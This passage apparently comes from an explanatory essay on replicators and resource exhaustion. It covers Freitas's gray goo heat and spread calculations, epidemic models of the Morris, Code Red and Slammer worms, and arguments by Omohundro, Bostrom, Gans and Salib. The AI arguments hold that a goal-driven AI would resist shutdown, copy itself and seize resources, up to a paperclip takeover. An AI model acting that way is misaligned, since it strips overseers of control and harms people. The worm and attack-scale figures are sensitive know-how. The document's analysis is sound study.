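Replicators could get little energy from rock. Its natural radioactivity releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic meter, while Freitas estimates that working nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic meter of machinery. Living matter would provide both carbon and fuel. A typical square meter of land carries about 10 kilograms of it, containing roughly ten times the energy that eight hours of bright sunshine would deliver to the same area.

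Freitas estimates the world's biomass at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, 23 percent of it carbon. That is enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines made mostly of diamond-like carbon. His smallest plausible replicator has 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and copies itself in 100 seconds. If every new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the mass grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in each replication time. Converting the biosphere then takes

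t = 100 s × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 s

or about two hours. If each copy has to be complete before it starts work, the process takes 109 doublings and three hours. With Drexler's replication time of 1,000 seconds, it takes 30 hours.

Scarce elements would slow replication. The nanomachine designs that Freitas examined contain between 3.7 and 8 percent sulfur, but the human body, which he used to represent living matter, contains only 0.2 percent. Waiting for enough sulfur could make replication take up to 41 times as long, or three and a half days instead of two hours. This is a problem of closure, and a designer could reduce it by choosing other materials. One of the designs is already 91 percent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

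Distance is also a weak limit on how fast replicators could spread. Drifting at 10 meters per second, the average wind speed, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. The time falls with the square root of the number of release sites, to six hours for 10,000 sites and 40 minutes for a million. Someone would first have to distribute the replicators to those sites, perhaps from aircraft.

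There is also a lower limit on speed, because plants grow back. Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass each year to outpace this regrowth.

### The heat of copying

Waste heat is a much tighter limit. Drexler estimated that building with carbon-rich materials would give off about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of product, unless designers made a special effort to save energy. A kilogram of replicators that doubles every 100 seconds would therefore give off about a million watts.

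The Earth can shed extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. Freitas uses a simplified Earth that absorbs 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, radiates almost perfectly and has no greenhouse gases. If its surface temperature in kelvins is T, the replicators can give off

P = 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts

without warming it further. With no replicators, the temperature is 281 kelvins, or 8 °C. At 285 kelvins, the Earth radiates 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts, which leaves room for 10¹⁶ watts from the replicators. That is about a thousand times the power people were generating in 2000.

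The time needed to convert the biosphere with 4 °C of warming follows in two steps:

- Heat to release: 5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg = 5 × 10²³ J
- Time: 5 × 10²³ J / 10¹⁶ J/s = 5 × 10⁷ s, or about 20 months

The table repeats this calculation for higher temperatures and for replicators that waste less energy.

| Surface temperature | Heat the replicators can release, watts | Time at 100 MJ/kg | Time at 10 MJ/kg | Time at 0.1 MJ/kg |
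|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4 months | 11 days | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 weeks | 5 days | 70 minutes |
| 100 °C | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 16 days | 38 hours | 23 minutes |

Faster replicators heat the Earth more, so satellites and weather stations would detect them sooner. Freitas chose 4 °C because he thought climatologists would immediately detect a rise of about that size. At 100 °C the water in living things boils, which rules out any chemistry in solution the replicators might need.

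If the replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds and let the Earth's surface reach 27 °C, they hit the heat limit less than two hours after the first one starts work. By then they weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001 percent of the Earth's biomass. After that, their total mass can grow by only about 500,000 tons a second, however many of them there are. Growth is then linear, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

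The rate of energy release therefore limits the replicators much more tightly than the amount of food does. They would need another 69 seconds to consume a biosphere twice as large if they were still growing exponentially, but twice as long once heat limits them. Copying in one second instead of 100 would shorten the process by at most two hours out of several months.

### Twenty months or four

The 20-month figure is less reliable than the principle behind it. Freitas assigns the full 5 × 10²³ joules to the final doubling, although that doubling converts only half the biomass. In his 27 °C example, he then doubles the time to account for the earlier rounds of copying and gets seven months. Doubling the time for the case with 4 °C of warming would likewise give more than three years.

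The heat total also looks too large. Drexler estimated 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished machine, and the biosphere has enough carbon for only 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines, so building them would release 1.2 × 10²³ joules. Burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules by Freitas's own calculation, so the replicators' food could not supply five times as much. Sunlight could help power them, but it would add no heat, because this simplified Earth already absorbs all of it. The replicators would need four to five months, not 20, to release between 1 and 1.2 × 10²³ joules. A more realistic figure for how well the Earth's surface radiates would add about 40 percent to that time.

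The computer scientist Hal Finney raised a different objection in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000): replicators meant to stay hidden would be designed to save energy, so an estimate for wasteful machines does not apply to them. Plants already need only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas's estimate of seven months falls to about three weeks.

Robert Bradbury, who had commented on Freitas's drafts, replied in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that saving energy means working slowly, and that he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient. But copying slowly delays the replicators little when heat limits them. Suppose a more efficient type gives off 10 megajoules per kilogram and takes 100 times as long to copy itself, nearly three hours. It reaches the 27 °C limit after eight or nine days and finishes in about a month, still much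 sooner than the fast, wasteful type. Bradbury's better argument is that nobody had shown how to build such an efficient machine.

### Noticing and responding

Finney also thought it absurd to treat global temperature as the first warning, since people would notice the loss of New York. Bradbury agreed that the paper only sets outer limits. Any real outbreak would probably attract attention long before it warmed the planet by 4 °C.

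Freitas argued that defenders against such replicators have the advantage because they can stockpile machines in advance and because destroying a complex device takes less energy than building one. He proposed close surveillance by 10²¹ microscopic monitors, which would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would fill 1,000 cubic meters and use 10 gigawatts.

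Finney objected that these monitors would be among the most advanced nanomachines imaginable, while the attackers would be less efficient than green plants. By the time anyone could build the monitors, he wrote, gray goo could have destroyed the world ten times over. Bradbury answered that surveillance could start with existing instruments that measure heat and gases, and improve as the threat developed. Such surveillance would give early warning but would not supply the defenders. Yudkowsky (2000), in a second *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that hostile replicators would wait to be caught, since people could not reliably protect even their own computers.

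### Seabed, sky and stone

Freitas also considered "gray plankton", replicators that would feed first on methane frozen into the seabed rather than on living things, and later move onto land. This methane holds roughly ten times as much carbon as the biosphere. He calculated that the replicators' heat would be detectable before they had consumed a billionth of the available carbon in the sea.

"Gray lichens" would be replicators made of minerals and powered by sunlight. Even if they covered all the land and used 30 percent of the daylight, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere, because sunlight arrives at a limited rate.

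"Gray dust" would float in the air, run on sunlight and take its carbon from carbon dioxide. In Freitas's example, each particle is about half a micrometer across and copies itself in 46 minutes. The population grows exponentially for two days, until the particles begin to shade one another. Growth is then linear, and the particles take another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon in the air.

This scenario leaves the least time to react. The dust goes from blocking 1 percent of the sunlight to blocking nearly all of it in three and a half hours, while Freitas's proposed cleanup, a fleet of tiny machines towing nets through the air, needs about a day for one sweep. Sensitive dust monitors might detect the particles much earlier.

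In Freitas's calculation, the particles cannot be much smaller because they need a thick shield against ultraviolet light. Yudkowsky objected that Freitas assumes a single broken chemical bond disables a particle. That assumption is cautious when showing that nanomachines can work, but not when setting an upper limit on how fast they can spread, because sturdier particles could be smaller and copy themselves faster.

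Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from replicators that could consume only a few materials, such as tire rubber and the tar in asphalt. These would be simpler to design than omnivorous replicators, and vehicles would spread them along the roads they consumed.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

All these calculations assume that somebody can build the replicators. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible because their robotic "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms they were handling, and the atoms would stick to them.

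*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which they argued about these machines. Drexler replied to Smalley that he had never proposed using fingers to handle individual atoms. His machines would position reactive molecules so that they reacted, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbors during the reaction. Cells already do precise chemistry without fingers, using enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins.

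Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. If the machine used real enzymes, it would need water and could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had developed. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would replace water and enzymes, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond. Smalley ended by arguing that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. He expected that a robot arm could perform very few reactions reliably.

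Smalley's claim about water is the weaker part of his case, since much industrial chemistry works without water. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said in 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. The objection about unreliable reactions is harder to dismiss, because a replicator needs a reaction for every bond in its body, and Drexler had calculations but no working machine.

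Many participants at a 2003 workshop sided with Smalley and thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). This claim is too strong if applied to all replicators, because bacteria are self-replicating machines of about the right size. In a 2014 interview with Open Philanthropy, the physicist Richard Jones was more optimistic about "soft" nanomachines, which assemble themselves as biological ones do, than about "hard" ones, which follow the principles of mechanical engineering.

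To consume the biosphere, gray goo would have to do more than bacteria can. A bacterium can copy itself in as little as 15 to 20 minutes, but only on certain foods and at suitable temperatures, and Bradbury noted that no single organism has ever taken over the living world. A replicator that digests everything, withstands heat and sunlight, and outgrows its competitors would have to outperform evolved organisms in several ways at once. The exchange between Drexler and Smalley did not settle whether this is possible or how long it would take.

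### Factories that cannot forage

By 2003 Drexler was proposing to make things with desktop "nanofactories", and no longer with free-living assemblers. In his letters to Smalley, he described nanofactories in which fixed machines pass parts along conveyors and join them into larger products. Phoenix (2003) worked out a detailed design in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* and concluded that the factory should be able to duplicate itself.

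In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler discussed gray goo in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarized their message that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. A factory can make the parts for another factory without being able to move around, live off natural materials or mutate. The number of factories could still double repeatedly, but only while people kept supplying purified chemicals, power and instructions.

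This is a good answer to the fear of an accident. A machine that depends on special chemicals cannot live in a forest, just as a car cannot refuel itself from trees. Freitas had also thought omnivorous replicators highly unlikely to arise by accident, since designing them would take long and deliberate effort.

Someone might still try to build such a replicator deliberately. Phoenix and Drexler thought that this would be very difficult and that nobody would have much reason to try, because other weapons would be easier to make, but they still wanted a ban on dangerous replicators. Freitas had called for an immediate moratorium on building any artificial device that forages and copies itself. But Freitas and Merkle opposed a ban on all nanotechnology research, because they expected it to fail and to slow down people working on defenses more than anyone else.

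The heat limit offers little protection against a deliberate attack. Attackers could let their replicators multiply quietly, stop the copying early and then use the machines to destroy living things instead of turning them into more replicators. Freitas estimates that replicators weighing 0.06 percent as much as a human body could kill a person in one second. Enough to kill eight billion people would weigh about 340,000 tons. Replicators that double every 100 seconds would have to reach about 30 times that mass before the heat from their copying warmed the Earth by 4 °C.

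## 1988–2003: Computer worms in a finite population of machines

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network without human help. Monitoring stations have recorded several outbreaks in detail, providing better measurements than exist for any other artificial replicator. Replication times for gray goo, by contrast, are only calculations, because nobody has built it. The resource a worm needs is vulnerable machines, meaning those on which it can install itself, and their number is finite.

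Some early worms did useful work, much like the prime-searching program. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) describes five that John Shoch and Jon Hupp wrote at Xerox's Palo Alto research center in 1982 for jobs such as posting announcements. Researchers gave up on worms as tools once they realized how much harm a malfunction could do.

### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that he hoped nobody would notice. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal against his conviction, describes what went wrong. Each copy was supposed to use little computing time, and before installing itself it checked whether the computer already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would make their computers give a false "yes", so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it got a "yes". Computers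 were routinely shut down every week or two, which removed the worm, and he expected this to keep copies from piling up on any one machine.

Copies accumulated anyway, because even when every machine on the network already has one, one contact in seven still produces another. The number of copies therefore keeps growing exponentially, at a seventh of the original rate. Shutdowns can prevent this only if a copy makes fewer than seven contacts in its week or two of life. A copy that made one contact an hour would make at least 168 in that time, enough for 24 successors.

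The Morris worm used up the available computing time before it ran out of vulnerable machines. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, it erased no data and took systems down only through the load it put on them. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

### Code Red and the epidemic equation

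Code Red spread among computers running Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Its first version chose addresses with a random number generator that always started from the same values, so every copy worked through the same lists in the same order. New copies began by trying machines that earlier copies had already reached. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) report in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that this version grew only linearly and never reached many machines. A corrected version, in which each copy tried different addresses, appeared on July 19 and reached more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.

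Staniford and his colleagues modeled the outbreak with three quantities. N is the number of vulnerable machines, a is the share of them that already have a copy, and K is the number of new machines that one copy can find and infect per hour at the start. Once a share a has a copy, that share of a copy's finds is wasted, so it gains only K(1 − a) machines per hour. The Na existing copies therefore add, in a short time dt,

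N da = Na × K(1 − a) dt

Dividing by N and dt gives

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

This is Verhulst's logistic equation, but its ceiling is a number of real machines, which someone could in principle count. While a is close to zero, 1 − a is close to 1, so the share grows as e^(Kt) and doubles every 0.693/K hours. When half the machines have a copy, finding an untouched one takes twice as long as at the start, and when nine-tenths do, it takes ten times as long. The full solution is

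a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines have a copy.

Staniford and colleagues estimated K from the hourly number of connection attempts at a single site. Because the copies chose addresses at random, the number of attempts there was proportional to the number of copies on the whole Internet. The best fit was K = 1.8 per hour, or a doubling time of 23 minutes. With this value of K, the worm would take 4.6 hours to spread from one machine to 1 percent of 360,000 vulnerable machines, and another 5.1 hours to reach 99 percent.

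Moore and colleagues fitted the same equation to their own data and got a K of 1.6 per hour. In the equation, growth is fastest when half the machines have a copy. The rate at that point is KN/4, or 2,400 new machines a minute with their value of K. They observed a peak of just over 2,000 a minute.

The equation assumes that N and K stay constant, that copies choose targets at random, and that a machine never loses its copy. K itself depends on how many machines are vulnerable. There are about 4.3 billion (2³²) Internet addresses of the kind these worms searched, so a copy that makes s attempts per hour should find

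K = s × N/2³²

vulnerable machines per hour. A larger stock therefore runs out sooner, the opposite of what happened with the prime-searching program's fuel. With twice as many vulnerable machines, K would also double, and the time for one copy's descendants to reach 99 percent of them would fall from 9.7 hours to 5.0. The formula is only a rough guide. Code Red copies made about 11 attempts per second, which would give K = 3.3 per hour, about twice the fitted value.

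### Slammer fills the network

On January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone led to canceled flights and failed cash machines.

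| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Attempts per copy | 11 per second | about 4,000 per second |
| New machines per copy, early on | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | 7 per minute |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Doubling time from the equation | 23 to 26 minutes | 5.9 seconds |

Slammer spread faster than Code Red because each copy could contact addresses at a higher rate. A Code Red copy spent most of its time waiting for an address to answer, or for the attempt to time out, before it could try the next one. Slammer fitted into a single message of 404 bytes that needed no answer, so a copy could send messages as fast as its connection allowed. Slammer had only about a fifth as many machines to find, which offset part of this advantage.

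The published doubling times for Slammer and Code Red appear to be replication times, meaning the time one copy takes to infect one new machine. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) equates 7 new machines per minute per copy with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which is roughly 60/7. Because new copies begin searching immediately, the population doubles in 0.693 of that time, or 5.9 seconds. Code Red's published 37 minutes is likewise close to one hour divided by 1.6, its number of new machines per copy per hour. The correction shortens both times by the same factor, so Slammer still spread about 260 times as fast as Code Red.

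Slammer's growth then slowed, well before it ran out of machines to infect. After about three minutes, the copies were making 55 million attempts per second, and large parts of the network could carry no more traffic. New copies competed with existing ones for the same connections. If 75,000 machines were sending by then, each averaged about 730 attempts per second, less than a fifth of the early rate.

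With total attempts fixed at 55 million per second, and spread evenly over 4.3 billion addresses, an untouched machine has a 1.3 percent chance of receiving one each second. The epidemic equation becomes

da/dt = 0.013(1 − a)

The growth rate no longer depends on the number of copies, just as it didn't when heat limited the nanoscale replicators. Without this limit, according to the original equation, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90 percent of them in two to three minutes.

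Bandwidth is a reusable resource, so the network could recover once the copies stopped sending. Until then, their traffic cut many infected sites off from the Internet.

### One successor per copy

Owners can remove a worm by restarting or cleaning a machine, disconnecting it, or installing a patch, a software correction that makes the machine immune. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, start from a standard epidemic model in which infected machines drop out at a constant rate γ and never catch the worm again. With S untouched vulnerable machines and I machines spreading the worm,

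dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = (βS − γ)I

Here β is the rate at which one copy finds any particular machine, so K equals βN at the start. These are the forest equations with no regrowth and one new agent per unit of resource.

A copy lasts for an average time of 1/γ, during which it makes βS/γ successors. The worm spreads only while this number is above one. The number of untouched machines at which growth stops is

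S = γ/β

which corresponds to R* in the forest model. An outbreak that starts below this level dies out, even if most of the vulnerable machines are still untouched.

If K is 1.8 per hour and the average copy of Code Red survives for ten hours, it makes 18 successors at first. To bring this down to one, people would have to remove copies after an average of 33 minutes, or patch 17 out of every 18 vulnerable machines in advance. For Slammer, at 7 new machines per minute, they would have less than nine seconds on average to remove a copy. Many sites started blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, and the blocking worked well, but Moore and colleagues point out that it did not limit the spread because almost every vulnerable machine already had a copy.

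In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) treat a worm's spread as a branching process, in which the number of successors each copy leaves depends partly on chance. They use the model to design an automatic defense that contains a worm in its early stages. Such a defense need not be as fast as the worm if it limits how many attempts each machine can make to reach new addresses. Code Red needed about 12,000 attempts to find one vulnerable machine, and Slammer about 57,000. If the network cut off any machine before it made that many, the average copy would leave less than one successor, no matter how quickly it made its attempts.

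### Patching and reinfection

Patching a machine protects it and leaves the remaining copies of the worm with fewer targets. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on July 19, as programmed, and returned on August 1. Staniford and colleagues found that K had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour. Since K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, they inferred that slightly less than 40 percent of those machines were still vulnerable.

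A direct survey suggests that more machines were still vulnerable than the change in K implies. It is better evidence, because K also depends on how quickly each copy can make contact. *Code-Red* reports daily tests, starting on July 24, of 10,000 of the machines infected in July. The patched share was rising by only 1.5 percent a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage, and had reached about 32 percent when the worm came back. It then doubled to 64 percent. The worm still reached about 275,000 addresses by the end of the first day of the August outbreak.

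Restarting a machine removed Code Red from its memory but left the machine vulnerable. In the equations, restarting acts like regrowth, since it turns an occupied machine back into an untouched one:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a) − γa

The infected share then settles at 1 − γ/K. If K is 1.8 per hour and owners restart their machines once a day, about 98 percent of the machines are infected at any given time. On July 19 the worm reinfected many machines while their owners were still installing the patch.

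Code Red's return is also relevant to the dispute over whether Tipler's self-copying probes would all stop when instructed to. Nearly all copies of the worm stopped at midnight as instructed. A few were on machines with wrong clocks, and Staniford and colleagues report that these kept the worm alive until its program allowed it to spread again.

### The two-factor model

In the simple epidemic equation, the number of infected machines never falls. But Code Red's connection attempts declined over the last few hours of July 19, before the programmed stop. Zou and colleagues explained the decline with two factors. People were removing both infected and untouched machines from the worm's reach, and the worm's traffic was overloading some routers, the devices that direct data across the Internet. Their model keeps the constant removal rate for infected machines and adds patching of untouched ones,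 which speeds up as more people hear about the worm. The contact rate falls as the number of spreading machines, I, rises:

β = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

In the worked example, the exponent η is 3, and each copy initially makes 16 successors before removal. If half of all the machines were spreading the worm, congestion would cut the contact rate to an eighth of its initial value. At most half the machines would still be untouched, so a copy would make at most 16 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1 successor. The number of machines spreading the worm can therefore never exceed half the total. With removal but no congestion, the number would keep growing until only a sixteenth of the machines were untouched.

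The model fits the rise and decline of the outbreak much better than the simple equation does. It also lowers the estimate of how far Code Red spread. Staniford and colleagues thought the worm had found nearly all its potential hosts by the evening of July 19, while Zou and colleagues estimated that it had reached about 60 percent.

That figure is uncertain because nobody had counted the vulnerable machines, and Zou and colleagues chose the model's parameters to fit the data. They also cite more than 150,000 infected machines that had become inactive before midnight as evidence of removal. But Moore and colleagues found that most machines that became inactive did so in the last hour before midnight, and attribute the surge to the worm's programmed stop. Removal and congestion probably slowed Code Red, but it is not clear how much each contributed.

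### Fixed programs and reusable machines

None of these worms could improve its own design. Code Red's growth changed from linear to exponential because a person corrected the program. Slammer also had errors in its random number generator, which limited each copy to trying only part of the Internet's addresses, and the errors remained in all of its tens of thousands of copies. A worm that carries an AI model might be able to correct such errors itself.

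The worms also occupied their hosts without using them up. Once restarted and patched, a machine was as useful as before, and most of the systems the Morris worm infected were back online within days. Gray goo would consume its hosts, but it could turn raw material into more replicators, whereas a worm's population was limited by the number of machines people had built and connected.

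## 2008–2026: Whether agents with a fixed objective would exhaust their resources

Reindeer keep breeding whether or not the lichen will last, and a computer worm copies itself because it is programmed to. An agent that pursues a goal could predict how making more copies of itself would affect its supplies, and stop before they ran out. It could also spend its resources on improving itself instead. From 2008 on, computer scientists, philosophers, economists and lawyers asked what such an agent would do.

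### Resources as a means to almost any end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that a robot built only to play chess will, unless its designers take special care, resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It will do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games while switched off and can find better moves with more computing power. More resources help with almost any goal, because every computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and energy.

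The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental goals, which are goals an agent pursues because they serve some other goal. These include staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. He also argues that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable agent would not necessarily find its goal pointless and drop it. His example in *Superintelligence* (2014) is an AI that runs a factory and whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips.

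These arguments imply that an agent has a reason to acquire resources, but other reasons can outweigh it. More computers are no use to the chess robot if getting them takes longer than the match.

### A world divided into regions

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares put the argument into mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They divide the world into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and an action can change the region, use up resources or release them. Resources from one region can pay for actions in another, but the agent can never spend more than it has. The total value of a plan is the sum of the values the agent assigns to what happens in each region:

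U = U₁(h₁) + U₂(h₂) + … + Uₙ(hₙ)

Here hᵢ is the history of region i. Suppose the agent is indifferent to what happens in one region. If the agent can extract more resources from this region than the extraction uses, and if the surplus makes a strictly better result possible elsewhere, then no optimal plan leaves the region alone. Any plan that does can be improved by adding the extraction and using the surplus elsewhere, because the value of the region stays the same and the total rises.

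The prime-searching program might be indifferent to a forest that holds 1,000 units of wood. If felling the trees takes 100 units of fuel, the program gains 900 units for its search, so its best plan includes felling them. It would spare the forest only if it valued the standing trees more than the primes it could find with those 900 units.

The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows how every region responds to its actions. People and other agents can appear only as part of a region's fixed response, so nobody bargains with the agent or changes tactics to stop it. The theorem shows only that the agent will draw on the region, and how much it takes and how quickly depend on its goal.

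### Goals with an end

If the program's goal is to find just 1,000 primes, more fuel can't improve the result once it has found them, so the theorem no longer applies. Bostrom doubts that limiting the goal is enough. An AI with the goal of making a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, because it may have miscounted. It might therefore make extra ones, or keep recounting with better and better equipment.

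The result depends on whether the agent has any reason to save resources. For example, an agent might value success at 1 and the fuel for each recount at 0.001, with each recount dividing the chance of an unnoticed error by 100. If that chance starts at 1 percent, the first recount adds 0.0099 to the expected value, which is more than the fuel is worth. The second would add only about 0.0001, so the agent stops after one. But if saved fuel is worth nothing to the agent, every recount is worthwhile, however small the gain.

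Designers could also let the agent stop once it is 95 percent sure of success. Bostrom points out that such an agent might still choose an enormous project if that was the first adequate plan it found.

### How patience affects a renewable resource

An agent whose goal has no end will eventually use up any stock of fuel that doesn't renew itself. If it doesn't mind waiting, it has no reason to hurry. An agent that computes primes, for example, gets the same number from a million units of fuel whether it takes five months or a thousand years. If the resource is renewable, whether any remains depends on how patient the agent is.

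In *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark used fisheries and whaling to show that a single owner with no competitors may find it most profitable to wipe out a species. Biologists and economists already knew that many competing hunters can cause an extinction.

The reason is discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains than to earlier ones. Let δ be the discount rate, and let the forest from the earlier equations regrow at ρR(1 − R/K). Leaving one more unit of wood standing increases regrowth by ρ(1 − 2R/K) units a day. The owner gains by leaving it as long as this return is higher than δ, so if felling costs nothing, the best amount to leave standing is

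R = (K/2)(1 − δ/ρ)

With K = 1,000 units and ρ = 0.05 a day, the results are:

| Discount rate per day | Wood left standing | Harvest per day afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 400 | 12 |
| 3% | 200 | 8 |
| 5% or more | 0 | 0 |

An owner with a discount rate of 10 percent a day gets 1,000 units of wood immediately by felling the whole forest. If it felled half and harvested the regrowth, it would get 500 units immediately and 12.5 a day forever, but at that discount rate the future wood is worth only 125 units now. Even a small remnant of the forest grows by no more than 5 percent a day, which is less than the discount rate, so none of it is worth keeping.

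Clark's model also includes the cost of harvesting, which rises as animals become harder to find. Extinction is the most profitable policy only if the last animals are still worth more than they cost to catch. When 200 units are standing in the forest, an agent gathers just enough in its working life to replace itself. Below this level, it gathers less than its replacement requires, so the owner gains nothing by replacing agents that fail, however impatient the owner is.

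AI agents may be very impatient even if their goals have no discount rate. If an agent receives its final score on Friday, wood that would grow back on Saturday is worth nothing to it.

### One owner or many

A thousand copies with the same goal could manage a forest as a single owner would, or each could take what it can before the others do. In the earlier equations, where every agent turns all its wood into more agents, the population settles at 40 and the forest at 200 units. Those 40 agents gather eight units of wood a day and use all of it to replace agents that fail, so none is left for finding primes.

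An owner who wants as much spare wood as possible would run fewer agents. When the stock stays at R, the daily surplus is

(ρ/a)(1 − R/K) × (aR − d/e)

The daily surplus at a given stock of wood is the number of agents that keeps the stock at that level, multiplied by what each agent gathers minus the wood needed to replace it. The surplus is largest at 600 units of wood, with 20 agents. They gather 12 units a day and need four for replacements, which leaves eight for finding primes. These 20 agents do far more work toward the goal than 40 agents do with a forest of 200 units.

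The economist H. Scott Gordon had described the same loss in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). Fishermen keep joining an open fishery until none of them makes a profit.

A shared goal may not be enough to make copies conserve resources as a single owner would. Each copy also needs to know how many others there are and to trust that they will stop too. The Morris worm checked for other copies before installing itself, but its author did not trust the answers, so it sometimes installed itself regardless, and the copies overloaded the machines.

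### Gans's jungle

An agent that wants to get more done can copy itself or improve itself. A program can check a copy by comparing it with the original, bit by bit. This check doesn't work for an improved successor, which is supposed to be different and whose goal may have changed along with its abilities. Two papers argue that the risk of a changed goal would make a sensible AI hold back from improving itself.

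Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents take whatever they want from weaker ones. People's strengths s run from 0 to 1, and f(s) is the amount that people of strength s own. An AI that reaches strength y can take everything that weaker people own, but getting that strong costs c(y). It therefore chooses y to maximize

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

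If every increase in strength gains the AI more resources than it uses, the AI takes everything. Suppose everyone owns an equal share of resources that total 1, and reaching strength y uses y²/4. The AI then increases its strength to y = 1, using a quarter of the world's resources to do so and keeping the other three-quarters. If each level of strength requires four times as many resources, the AI stops at y = 0.5 and leaves half the resources with their owners.

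Gans then assumes instead that an AI can improve only by creating other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in power. This specialist would be stronger than its creator and would want resources for itself, so it would take the creator's resources too. A paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips if it switched on such a specialist, so it leaves the specialist off. It would still create research specialists, because they have no power to seize anything and it can withhold resources from them. In this model, AIs get resources only through voluntary trade, so people are no worse off.

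Gans considers two objections. The first is that the paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of collecting resources for its creator. Gans answers that the specialist could never be sure it had collected enough power, so it would keep using resources that its creator wanted for paperclips. The second is that an AI might improve itself without creating a separate agent or changing its goal. If so, the earlier result returns and the AI may take everything. Gans leaves open whether this is possible, though the conclusion depends on it.

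An agent in the model has no reason to avoid copying itself, because a faithful copy wants the same thing as the original. An army of copies would pose no danger to people in Gans's jungle, but only because agents there, unlike real ones, can't combine their strength.

### Salib's three capabilities

The legal scholar Peter Salib reaches a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that the standard reasons for people to fear AIs more capable than themselves also apply to an AI considering a more capable successor. Alignment, here meaning making a system pursue its maker's goals, is hard for people and may be just as hard for AIs.

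An AI that trains its successor with the same reward function, the formula that scored its own behavior during training, may not pass on its own goal, because trained systems often learn goals that only resemble the one their reward describes. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys. Similarly, an AI that earned rewards for making paperclips might come to value bending metal, while a successor trained with the same reward might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure. The first AI also could not write its learned goal directly into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to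 interpret.

Salib thinks that even exact copies could be rivals. Training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so its goal may refer to itself. If two copies each want to bend as much metal as possible personally, they will compete for metal. But Salib's example is an AI that wants to maximize "the metal that AI1 bends", and a copy with exactly that goal would work for AI1. The two become rivals only if the goal means "the metal that I bend", and it isn't obvious that rewarding an agent for its own performance produces such a goal.

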